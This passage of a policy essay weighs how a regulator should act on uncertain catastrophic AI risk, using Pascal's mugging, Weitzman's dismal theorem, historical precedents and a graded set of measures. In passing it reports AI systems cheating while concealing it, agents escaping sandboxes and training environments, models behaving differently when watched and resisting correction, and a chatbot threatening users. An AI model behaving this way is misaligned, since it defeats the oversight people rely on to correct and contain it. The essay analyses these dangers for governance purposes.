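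They recommend building resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. Many of their proposals are "no regret" policies that should be useful whatever happens with AI. Governments could fund research on risks, hire more technical experts, require developers to be transparent and to report harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems. People on both sides could accept most of these policies, so governments might adopt them sooner than more ambitious ones.

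These policies would also help the regulator if the danger is real. Whistleblowers might reveal that a developer had hidden a bad test result, and research might narrow the gap between 0.38% and 3%. But even if the regulator adopts every policy on the list, it still has to decide whether to approve the developer's system, delay it or refuse it.

Approving the system at once means the no-regret policies have to provide the protection that delay would have provided. At a probability of 3%, they would have to avert more than about two-thirds of catastrophes, the same share that warnings from building in small steps would have to avert. This seems a lot to expect, because resilience mainly helps people cope with harm and recover from it. It helps most against cyberattacks, fraud or a failed product, and least against a loss of control from which nobody can recover.

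Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it would. If the danger from AI were like this, a year of research would be well worth doing. But astronomers could track the asteroid without bringing it closer, and nobody yet knows how to observe the developer's system that safely.

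Some of their other proposals are not robust by their own standard. They favour more competition between developers, including open releases that let anyone download and run a model. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously while staying ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A regulator that wanted to keep its options open could adopt the reporting rules, the research and the protections for whistleblowers now, and treat the open release of a frontier system as another decision it may be unable to reverse.

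## Check that the argument does not justify too much

The thresholds in the regulator's table fall as the assumed harm rises, so anyone who wants a system stopped can justify it by describing a worse disaster. Suppose an escaped system would be a trillion times as bad as the table assumes. Delay would then be better than going ahead at any probability above about one in 100 trillion, and permanent refusal would be better than delay above about one in 5 trillion. Nobody can be that sure that an AI system is safe, but the same is true of a new vaccine or a radio telescope if a critic can describe a way it might end the world.

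An argument that would justify stopping everything gives the regulator no particular reason to stop this system. Before acting on the experts' warning, the regulator should therefore check whether the same reasoning would apply equally well to a danger that hardly anyone takes seriously.

### Wagers, muggings and aliens

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence however improbable it seems, because the possible reward is infinite. The usual reply is that many gods are possible, and some would reward the opposite bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If every bet has some chance of an infinite reward, that reward gives no reason to choose one bet over another.

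Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, gave a version of Pascal's wager without infinities. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in full. A few symbols are enough to name such a number, so the threatened harm can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. The many-gods reply is weaker here because the finite possibilities on each side have to cancel exactly, or the slightest imbalance, multiplied by all those lives, outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory answer, but he would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than paid. His case for halting AI doesn't rely on a tiny probability of enormous harm, since he thinks catastrophe is nearly certain.

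*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay Pascal tomorrow with interest. Pascal gives him a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping his word. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents, Pascal replies that such a large repayment is much less likely. The mugger then claims magic powers, and Pascal concedes a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

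Pascal probably went wrong before he multiplied the probability by the payoff. With the ordinary offers he lowered the probability as the promise grew, but then he agreed to one probability for promises of any size and let the mugger choose the size afterwards. A regulator would make the same mistake if it conceded "some small chance of disaster" before hearing how large the disaster was. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives a more practical reason to refuse, which is that a person who pays once will get similar demands from everyone else who can make up a large number. This applies even more to a regulator, because its reasoning is public.

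Narayanan and Kapoor think the case for restricting AI has drifted towards this pattern. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask how readers would react if the two of them announced an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence, and a good record of predicting elections wouldn't replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that if extinction counts as unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, preventing it becomes everyone's permanent top priority, as in Pascal's wager.

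They also raise a separate objection, that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic policies. But 1% isn't a tiny probability, and people routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the case for some causes that critics call muggings is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. Large precautions may be correct if 1% is a sound estimate. If it is a guess, the problem is the lack of support for the number, which the alien example shows without any reference to Pascal.

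### When the expected loss has no limit

Suppose each disaster on an endless list is ten times as bad as the one before. If each is also a hundredth as probable, it adds a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is a fifth as probable, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they become more extreme.

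*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when people don't know how widely outcomes can vary. In its basic example, the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose width people have to estimate from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible widths produces a Student-t distribution, which looks similar to a bell curve but has fatter tails.

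The chance of ruin on this curve falls only as a power of its severity, but the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially as people approach ruin. The rise in value eventually outweighs the fall in probability, however many observations people have. The amount that society should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

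To get a finite answer, Weitzman limits how bad the worst outcome can be, using a parameter λ for how strongly people want to avoid the end of civilisation. If λ is 100, people would want about 1% more consumption in return for accepting a one-in-10,000 chance of it. With γ at 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability *q* of the end is

*qλ*/(1 + *qλ*).

| λ | Share worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk | Share worth giving up to remove a 3% risk |
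|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 99.7% |

The 83% is Weitzman's own example, and the other figures follow from the same formula. Nobody knows λ even to within a factor of ten, yet it determines whether a half-percent risk justifies giving up a third of all consumption or nearly all of it. Weitzman doesn't recommend spending all consumption on the climate, and concedes that applying the theorem literally might freeze all progress.

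The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One condition, he explains in the discussion draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), is that losing all consumption must be infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous.

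Second, the tail has to be very fat. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and estimated how quickly they become rarer with size. For the theorem to hold with a tail like that, people would have to be more averse to risk than economists normally observe. This evidence is less useful for AI because every country in the data had a surviving outside world to trade with or take aid from, and even the worst collapses left people alive to record them.

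The third objection matters most to the regulator. The theorem gives the value of eliminating a danger entirely, not the value of any policy, and the regulator can only choose between actions that change the danger by some amount. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would be irrelevant to how much to spend on deflection, however terrible they were.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers that his point did not depend on the infinity. Economists can remove it by capping the harm or cutting off the tail, but the result is then a very large number that depends on where they set the limit. That seems right, and the table above is an example. This dependence is a reason to distrust any precise answer that comes mainly from the size of the worst case, including the answer that people should give up nearly everything. By 2011 the two economists disagreed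 less. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes, but doubts that they are all equally worrying. Genetically modified crops seem unlikely to overrun wild plants, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and only the fittest have survived. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and an impact in the next two centuries is about 10,000 times less probable than Weitzman's climate disaster. Theory therefore limits the danger from crops, and observation limits the danger from asteroids. Weitzman's hunch in 2009 was that climate change was more critical than anything else on the list. But neither theory nor observation puts much of a limit on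 how badly a runaway AI system could behave, so by this test it belongs with climate change rather than with crops or asteroids.

### The black hole challenge

A regulator that treats the possible loss as finite still has to decide when to stop investigating. With ordinary risks, making a decision eventually becomes more important than learning more. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that this never seems to happen when the harm would end everything, because it always seems worth spending a little more time and money to be sure. Each such risk would then use up all the resources people have. Steel's rule of choosing the least costly adequate precaution doesn't help, because it leaves open how much precaution is adequate.

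If research works, greater potential harm justifies less additional delay than it might seem. Suppose each year of research exposes half of the remaining dangerous systems and lowers the value of a safe one by 5. At a 3% probability of danger, the regulator should wait two years. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, it should wait five years, and if it were 1,000 times worse, 12 years. Each doubling of the harm adds only about a year. But research may not keep exposing half of the remaining dangerous systems, and if the harm were a million times worse, the regulator should refuse permanently. So anyone who thinks the stakes are astronomical still needs a limit.

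Munthe suggests two ways to limit how much people must give up for precaution. The first is to look for an option that is good enough. Ten options might range from using a technology at once to never using it, with increasing amounts of investigation in between. If the fifth is good enough, choosing a less cautious option is irresponsible, and choosing a more cautious one is much harder to justify. The standard for "good enough" has to be absolute, because if it were a compromise between the available options, an enormous harm would move it towards spending everything. For example, people shouldn't give up clean drinking water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to pay for an escape to other stars. Munthe admits that nobody has worked out what the standard is.

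The second way is to set end points and exit points in advance. Munthe argues that people rarely start a task that seems endless, and that once they have started a large project, they keep finding reasons to extend it. Fixed limits help with both problems. They will be somewhat arbitrary, but they only have to work reasonably well. Munthe finds this approach slightly more promising.

Munthe also asks why people who want to give existential risks priority don't attend mass, as Pascal recommended, to insure against eternal torment. Häggström had answered that the evidence for hell is much poorer. Munthe replies that a cutoff for poor evidence is arbitrary, and that ignoring dangers because they are uncertain contradicts the main reason for worrying about existential risks.

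This reply probably goes too far. A low or uncertain probability can still be supported by reasons that other people can examine, whereas the mugger offers no reason beyond the claim itself. The regulator can ask for reasons without choosing a minimum probability. Munthe is right that this leaves open how good the reasons must be, but the earlier comparison of errors suggests that a measure that does little harm needs less support than a permanent ban.

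### Four checks

The regulator can ask four questions of anyone who warns of a catastrophe, and someone who warns of an alien landing could not answer any of them satisfactorily. What would cause the catastrophe? What supports the claim apart from how bad the outcome would be? Is there equally good evidence that the precaution would create a similar danger? Would the precaution reduce the risk?

| Check | An alien landing within ten years |
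|---|---|
| A stated causal mechanism | Other civilisations may exist, but nobody can explain why one would arrive this decade |
| Support apart from the stakes | None |
| No equally supported opposite danger | Building defences might provoke visitors who meant no harm |
| A measure that would reduce the risk | Nobody knows what would stop visitors who can cross interstellar space |

Loss of control over AI is harder to judge. People who take it seriously can describe a mechanism in steps, from training that produces unintended aims to a capable system that resists correction. Sceptics accept that the early steps happen but regard the later ones as storytelling. Narayanan and Kapoor report that forecasters in the persuasion tournament imagined an AI talking its way into critical systems, or accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The forecasters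 had no model that led to either outcome.

The support for the warning comes from incidents as well as from the stakes. The concealed cheating, the Hugging Face breach and Mythos 5's attack would be evidence of misbehaviour even if the predicted harm were minor. Sceptics answer that careless security explains much of what happened and that people were able to stop and study all of these systems. Both sides are partly right, because the incidents support the first steps of the mechanism, but only argument supports the last step, from misbehaviour to an irreversible escape.

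Critics of delay can point to opposite dangers, such as that a careless rival might take the lead, or that a pandemic might strike that the system would have helped to stop. The danger from a rival can't offset the experts' warning, because it assumes that such systems can escape. If that danger is real, it is a reason to prefer a measure that also covers the rival. The pandemic is a stronger objection, because pandemics certainly happen, and the regulator should count the lives a safe system might save. But to offset the warning, someone would also have to show that having this system a year earlier would save those lives.

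Whether loss of control passes the last check depends on the precaution proposed. Advocates of a year's delay expect researchers to find or fix some dangers in that time, while Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably make matters worse. Neither side has shown how much a year of research would achieve.

Loss of control therefore passes the first two checks in part, unlike an alien landing, and it could pass the others if the measure is well chosen. A sceptic can agree with this and still put the probability at 0.1%. The checks determine only whether a danger belongs in the calculation, and a danger that passes them can still be too improbable to act on.

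### Four dangers that scientists could not safely test

Scientists have several times faced a danger that a full test might cause. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the burning would spread through the atmosphere. The physicists couldn't test this safely, but they could calculate both rates. Hans Bethe soon concluded that the air would lose energy faster, and the United States exploded the first bomb in July 1945.

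Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They assumed that nitrogen reacts much more readily than they had reason to believe, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than the bombs of the time could produce. They nevertheless thought the experimental basis was unsatisfactory and wanted more work on the question.

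The atmosphere didn't ignite then or in hundreds of later tests, which agrees with the calculation. But the decision was defensible because physicists had done the main calculations beforehand, using pessimistic assumptions. They needed that margin because weapon calculations could miss important reactions. In 1954, American designers overlooked one in lithium and set off a bomb about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

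Particle colliders raised similar fears. Before a new collider opened on Long Island in 2000, people asked whether it might produce a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into the same kind of matter. Similar collisions had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider could produce, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

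The comparison is imperfect because whatever a cosmic ray creates usually flies onward at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Moon, while a collider can create slow particles that stay. So when physicists later assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, they turned to dense stars, which would stop even fast particles.

In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the earlier safety reports for treating small probabilities as reassuring in themselves. One report had put an upper limit of two in 100 million on the risk of a strangelet catastrophe. With 6 billion people alive, that still allowed for 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit in another report allowed for 60,000. Kent argued that the risk would have to be below about one in a quadrillion per year to be consistent with the rules on radiation, even without counting future generations.

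Kent was right that the physicists should have multiplied. But these figures were upper limits on the risk, and the true risk could have been far lower. One of the reports also relied on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist. An argument for precaution can easily prove too much if we treat the highest probability that the evidence allows as the best estimate. Both colliders went ahead without harm, as nearly every physicist had expected, but that doesn't settle how much assurance the physicists should have provided first.

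Biologists had much less theory to rely on. In the early 1970s Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

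About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work. They matched the containment to the estimated danger, and for riskier experiments they wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as evidence accumulated. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself.

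Recombinant DNA work has since become routine, and no epidemic has followed. The fear was probably a false alarm, at least for most of the work, though the containment makes it hard to be certain. The pause did little harm because it lasted about seven months, covered a short list of experiments, and ended when scientists had a way to continue in stages.

The newest case is mirror life. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape both the immune defences of people, animals and plants and the viruses that normally kill bacteria, and could then spread without any natural check. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells.

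Nobody has made such a bacterium, and releasing one to see what happens would be the catastrophe. But chemists have made mirror-image proteins, which enzymes struggle to break down and which tend to provoke weak immune responses. The scientists also noted that some ordinary bacteria can live on simple nutrients that are the same in both forms, in reply to the objection that mirror bacteria would starve because most food has the wrong form. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence shows that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

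Scientists and funders discussed the proposal at several meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. They disagreed largely about where research should stop, because some of the steps towards a mirror cell could also produce useful medicines. We can't yet tell from the outcome whether the warning was correct, and we never will if everyone follows the advice. The precaution is still easy to accept, since the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and few people had much to gain from one.

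### What AI has in place of physics

In all four cases, people found something they could study in place of the catastrophe. AI has counterparts to some of these substitutes, but not to the best ones.

| Case | What people could study instead | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Well-tested physics, with pessimistic assumptions | No theory that predicts a system's aims from its training |
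| Colliders | Natural collisions over billions of years | None |
| Recombinant DNA | Weakened bacteria, and animal experiments in containment | Weaker models in sandboxes, some with planted defects |
| Mirror life | Mirror-image molecules, and the known biology of immunity | Tests of separate abilities, and study of a model's internal workings |

The lack of a theory is the larger gap. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a bigger model will predict text, but not what it will try to do. Physicists could identify the temperature at which the margin was smallest, but no engineer can identify the level of capability at which a model would begin to resist correction, or show that no such level exists.

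AI also has no natural experiment equivalent to the collisions. The closest is perhaps the rise of humans, who took control of the planet from stronger animals because they were more intelligent, and people who fear AI often mention it. But it happened only once, and sceptics can reasonably call it a different experiment because evolution shaped humans to compete for survival, while developers train models to be useful.

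AI is therefore closer to the biology of 1975, when researchers had little theory but could work in stages behind barriers. Even this comparison makes AI look easier to test and contain than it is. Unlike a weakened bacterium, a model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently when watched, and the agents that reached Hugging Face got past the barriers around them. But engineers can copy a model exactly, rerun it thousands of times and examine every part of it, which no biologist could do with a bacterium.

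The incentives also differ. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of experiments, and the mirror-life researchers gave up something nobody was close to building. The developer and its rivals have already bought the chips. A few dozen scientists agreed easily, but companies with billions at stake will find it harder to agree, even if the evidence is just as good.

Physicists published safety arguments about the colliders that outsiders could check, and when critics found a weakness, they looked for better evidence. Developers sometimes overlook this and cite the colliders as a groundless scare that sensible people ignored. A developer who relies on this precedent should likewise state a margin of safety and the assumptions behind it, and explain why the margin would hold if the least certain assumption were wrong. The case against mirror bacteria rests on measured properties of real molecules,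 so an expert who cites mirror life should be able to say which measured properties of today's models take their place.

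## Choose a measure in proportion and set terms for ending it

A danger that passes the four checks could still justify anything from a reporting rule to a worldwide ban. The regulator can compare such measures in the same way as it compared delay with approval. Suppose a measure lowers the value of a safe system by *c* and prevents a share *s* of the catastrophes. It is then better than doing nothing when

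*p* > *c*/(*c* + 1,000*s*).

For a year's delay, *c* is 5 and *s* is 0.5, which gives the 1% threshold. The table applies the formula to five kinds of measures, from the least burdensome to the most lasting. The values for reporting rules and safeguards are guesses that only illustrate the comparison.

| Measure | Assumed *c* and *s* | Probability of danger it presupposes | What it would teach | What would end it |
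|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | 0.1 and 5% | 0.2% | What current systems can do and how they misbehave | A review showing that nobody uses the reports |
| Resilience | Pays for itself against ordinary attacks | None | Where defences fail | Nothing, though each programme needs a budget review |
| Safeguards on a model | 1 and 20% | 0.5% | How people and models get around them | Tests that make the danger improbable enough |
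| A year's delay | 5 and 50% | 1% | Whether researchers can expose or repair hidden defects | A fixed date, unless the research justifies an extension |
| Permanent ban | 100 and 100% | 9%, or 16% if delay is available | Little about the banned system | Evidence of safety that meets a stated standard |

### Gather evidence

The least burdensome measures require developers to tell the government what they know. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper et al. accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because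 those rules produce the missing evidence.

They list 15 goals of this kind. For example, developers would register their most advanced systems with the government even if they didn't plan to release them. Developers would also report serious incidents, document how they would shut a system down, and have an outside party assess the risks. Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and courts could compare a developer's documentation with that of its peers.

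Without such rules, developers have a reason not to write down what worries them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side in a lawsuit. Developers can also keep quiet about failures that have already happened. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

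Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have often demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these passages beside one from a 2024 letter against California's SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which.

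The resemblance to the debates over tobacco and climate change shows that people can ask for evidence in bad faith, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is real. The alarm was correct in both cases, and people who resisted false alarms presumably said much the same things. Researchers also had a kind of evidence about smoking that they can't have about an AI system that hasn't escaped yet. By 1965 they had linked smoking to lung cancer by studying large numbers of people who had fallen ill.

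Some developers already publish part of this evidence voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Casper and colleagues would probably still want a legal duty, since they warn that companies can reveal only what makes them look good.

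A reporting rule also needs a trigger, and lawmakers often use the amount of computing power used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train. A rule with this threshold could therefore miss some of the best models, depending on which stages of training it counts.

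Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, but think this matters little when the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is a good answer if the threshold covers too many models. If it covers too few, the regulator may not hear about the system it most needs to know about. The regulator should therefore set the threshold low or add a second trigger based on what a model can do.

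### Build resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to concentrate on resilience, also support many of these reporting rules. They are much warier of restrictions on what companies may build or release. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts people because of harms that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal processes of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

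By this standard, delaying the developer's system for a year is less extraordinary than it might seem. The delay is precautionary, but Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about misuse, where a company makes a tool and a criminal does the harm. If a system escapes by itself, the company that built it is directly responsible. A regulator using powers granted by a legislature also isn't bypassing normal government, though a president who stopped the same system by decree might be.

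A practical objection to restricting AI is that the restrictions won't hold. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain only a few months, governments urgently need to use that time to improve their defences. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully or pay security experts to find weaknesses in the networks of hospitals and power companies. The objection is weaker against delaying only the most advanced system, because few companies have enough chips to build it.

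Kapoor and Narayanan also give an example of a precaution that looks mistaken in hindsight. The US government restricted the export of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it to hide from the police. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Resilience does little against a harm nobody can recover from, but it may make such a harm less likely. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count measures that prevent harm after a shock as part of resilience, and they expect defences against human attackers to work against misaligned AI too. Fixing security flaws in computers, for example, makes it harder for an AI system to copy itself onto them, which can reduce the opportunity for a loss of control.

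Nobody knows how many escapes this would prevent. If it prevented a quarter of them, delay would prevent fewer, and the threshold for delay would rise from 1% to 1.3%. At 3%, the regulator would therefore still want the delay as well. Resilience also depends on many agencies working together, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US federal government isn't known for doing well.

They also ask advocates of restrictions to say where they would stop. Would they restrict models that anyone can download? Would every new model need approval? Could researchers still move to another country? If advocates can't answer, people will reasonably expect the demands to grow as AI improves. Anyone who argues for precaution should be able to answer these questions.

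### Add safeguards when tests can't rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this. It had ruled out the possibility for every earlier model but couldn't for Opus 4, so it activated the protections.

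The protections included filters that blocked certain conversations about such weapons, and security measures that made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Most users would hardly have noticed the filters, and Anthropic could still sell the model. Because a false alarm would have done so little harm, even a small probability of danger was enough to justify the protections.

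The same trigger works less well for loss of control, because safeguards against escape have to work against the model itself, whereas a filter can block a question about nerve gas however the model behaves. The words "rule out" are also a problem. No test can rule out an unconfirmable risk, so a rule that applied until a test did so would apply to every sufficiently capable system forever. The regulator could instead ask for enough evidence to bring the probability below a stated figure, such as the 0.5% in the table.

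A company can also change the triggers it sets for itself. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy behind ASL-3. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It relies more on regular risk reports, such as the one from August, which inform outsiders but don't stop anything by themselves.

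### Slow down while safety research catches up

Leading developers have recently accepted short delays. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic is postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic says no specific security incident prompted the decision. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

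These cases show that a leading company can survive a delay of some weeks, but they don't show what a year's delay would achieve. That depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan's model centres on how productive it would have to be for a regulator to keep two promises: that the monthly risk of losing control will stay below a ceiling, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

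The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The developer's computing power doubles every six months. It initially spends half of this power on building stronger models, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. The danger at any moment is

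*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*),

where *F* is how capable the best model is, *h* is the danger of running it, *k* is the danger of each step towards a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge from early research protects every later model, and each increase of about 0.7 in *S* halves the danger.

Without any safety knowledge, the danger of just running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times to get below it. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

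The true minimum is higher, because a developer that did only safety research would never build the stronger models. In Gan's practical policy, the developer does only safety research for a year and then follows its original path 12 months late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original research with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, it produces the 8% chance of catastrophe and the 13% five-year loss to customers mentioned earlier, with customers getting nothing in the first two years.

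The 75% and the 8% aren't quite comparable, because the first assumes full productivity and the second assumes 69% of it. At full productivity the same policy would leave a risk of only 2%. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would rise to 93.5%.

All these inputs are judgments. The 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. So does the productivity of safety research, because Gan chooses it to match the group's view that a stricter safety regime would cut the risk to 40%. But someone who finds 75% absurdly high can still use part of the result. If the risk at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5% and the ceiling falls in proportion, the required productivity is still at least 57%, and 69% for the practical policy.

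In the model, slowing down can also do harm. If safety research achieves nothing, a developer that has to spend less on research takes longer over each stage and so runs each dangerous AI model for longer. In one example, this raises the risk by about 5 percentage points. A year's pause at the very beginning still lowers the risk by about 5 points, because early AI models are nearly harmless and the developer later uses its extra computing power to pass through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after about 13 months raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on assuming that a step is no more dangerous when a developer takes it quickly, which many people would dispute.

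A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. If the danger stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. A regulator that wants to limit the total risk should therefore set a limit on it directly.

The running example assumes that a year of research deals with half of all dangers. This is reasonable by the standard of Gan's assumed productivity, at which a year of safety research at its usual share of computing power removes about 64% of the later danger. The regulator can also ask how far productivity could fall before the delay stopped being worthwhile. The regulator has to be more confident that safety research works when the danger is less probable, because the delay then requires higher productivity. At a 3% probability of danger, a year of repair work is worthwhile at only about a sixth of the assumed productivity. At 1% it requires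 more than half, and at 0.38% no productivity would be high enough.

### Agree on limits that rise with safety

A delay until a fixed date doesn't depend on how capable the system is. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

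Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier and published the company's scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in early December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but objects to relying on perplexity. The score reflects only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which makes it much better at tasks such as writing code. A limit based on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable. It would also be easy to game and would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

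Some experts fear that rewarding models for results gives them hidden aims. If a badly chosen limit leads to more of this kind of training, it might increase the actual danger while reducing the measured danger.

Anthropic's figures also include three models from August, September and November 2026 that it hasn't released. 机器之心 reports that the November model is markedly more capable than the company's best released model. A limit that applied only to releases would not have covered any of the three, even though a system can escape during testing.

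The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, a condition that seems better chosen than the yardstick. Researchers can test this safely with planted defects, and outsiders could repeat the test. The limit can change with the evidence, but only an outside authority could make a reluctant company comply with it.

### Prohibit, and say what would lift the ban

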